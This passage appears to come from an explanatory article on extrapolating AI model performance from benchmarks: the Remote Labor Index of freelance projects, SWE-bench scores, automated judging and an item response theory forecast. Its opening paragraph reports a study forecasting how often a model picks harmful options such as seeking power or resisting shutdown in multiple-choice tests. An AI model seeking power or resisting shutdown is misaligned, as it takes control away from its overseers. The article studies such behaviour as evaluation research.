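The method also worked fairly well for harmful choices, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the harmful option in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. Answering a multiple-choice question is much simpler than acting in a real system, though, so this is weak evidence about agents.

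All of these forecasts require the test queries and the later queries to come from the same population. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from a large pool that a language model had written in response to the same prompt, so the ten riskiest test queries are a fair guide to the riskiest of the next 90,000. Queries in real use can differ from the test queries, because attackers change their approach after a refusal and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A line fitted to chat queries also provides no evidence about how the model will act when it has access to a bank account.

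Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. That would help with familiar uses, but invented queries may leave out awkward cases, as the simulated patients in the Oxford study did. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, while widely used models receive billions a day.

### Paid freelance work as a check

High scores on digital tests suggest that a model could do a lot of paid work at a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

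In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent receives a client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with a professional's work on the same project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The index now lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, slightly below the 16.1% that The Decoder first reported, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. It has no score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

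The same models do far better on code. On SWE-bench Verified, Fable 5 scores 95.0% and Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% (Digital Applied, 2026), although models may have seen some of those tasks in training. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs, or 90%, on tasks for Rails, a popular toolkit for building web applications. Using that 90% to predict the success rate on the freelance projects would have given an estimate about 75 points too high.

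Much of this gap probably comes from the type of work, not from the difference between a sandbox and a real job. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which builds the parts of a web application that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform. Fable 5 might well have scored higher if the index had included it.

Time horizons are also a poor guide to these projects. By METR's curve (with *b* = 1), an agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 58% of 11.5-hour projects and fewer of the longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. Models still couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some art and coding projects that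 would take a person hours.

Even the index's own early trend was misleading. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that scores had barely moved and were still below 5%. Soon afterwards, Fable 5 scored more than three times as high. The rise from 2.5% to 4.2% over the previous months came from only about four more projects, too few to distinguish a standstill from rapid growth.

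Some of the later jump may be due to the harness. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. They could also spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from $30 at launch. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from improvements in the models.

Automatic grading would make such checks cheaper, but an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety scored new models too high. The Center had tuned it so that its average score for four older models matched the human one. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice what the human evaluators gave them. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that can't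 properly operate 3D software will miss this. The automated judge still ranked the models well (a correlation of 0.90), and evaluators could correct its scores by grading a random sample of each new model's work, as roboticists do with simulators.

The index tests only part of real work, since it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to appear. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score would therefore not show that a model could replace a freelancer.

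### Making the most of existing scores

Despite these failures, extrapolation is often worth doing. It can require little new data or computing. METR compared domains almost entirely with published scores, and once the ratings and test results are available, training the program that Zhou and colleagues use takes about four seconds per model on an ordinary computer processor. Extrapolation also doesn't expose patients to bad advice or maintainers to malicious code. For rare failures, a forecast may be the only evidence available before release, since a developer can't watch a billion real conversations first. The alternative is often an informal guess, which can be just as wrong, as the experts' and superforecasters' predictions for the laboratory trial were.

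Even one result from the target setting also makes extrapolation much easier. In item response theory, the ratio of two models' odds of success depends on their abilities and the steepness, but not on the test's difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, Fable 5's odds are 19 to 1 and Opus 4.8's are about 7.8 to 1, a ratio of 2.4. Opus 4.8's odds on the Remote Labor Index are 1 to 11, so if the steepness is the same on both tests, Fable 5's odds should be 2.4 times as high, which gives a success rate of about 18%. The measured rate was 15.8%.

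One pair of models is far too little to validate the method, and the larger budget may have helped Fable 5. But the 18% could not have been calculated from the coding scores alone, because they don't show how hard the freelance projects are. A developer could find that out by running an existing model on a sample of jobs from the target domain before the new model is ready. The forecast would still be too high if the new model had improved more on the tests than on the jobs.
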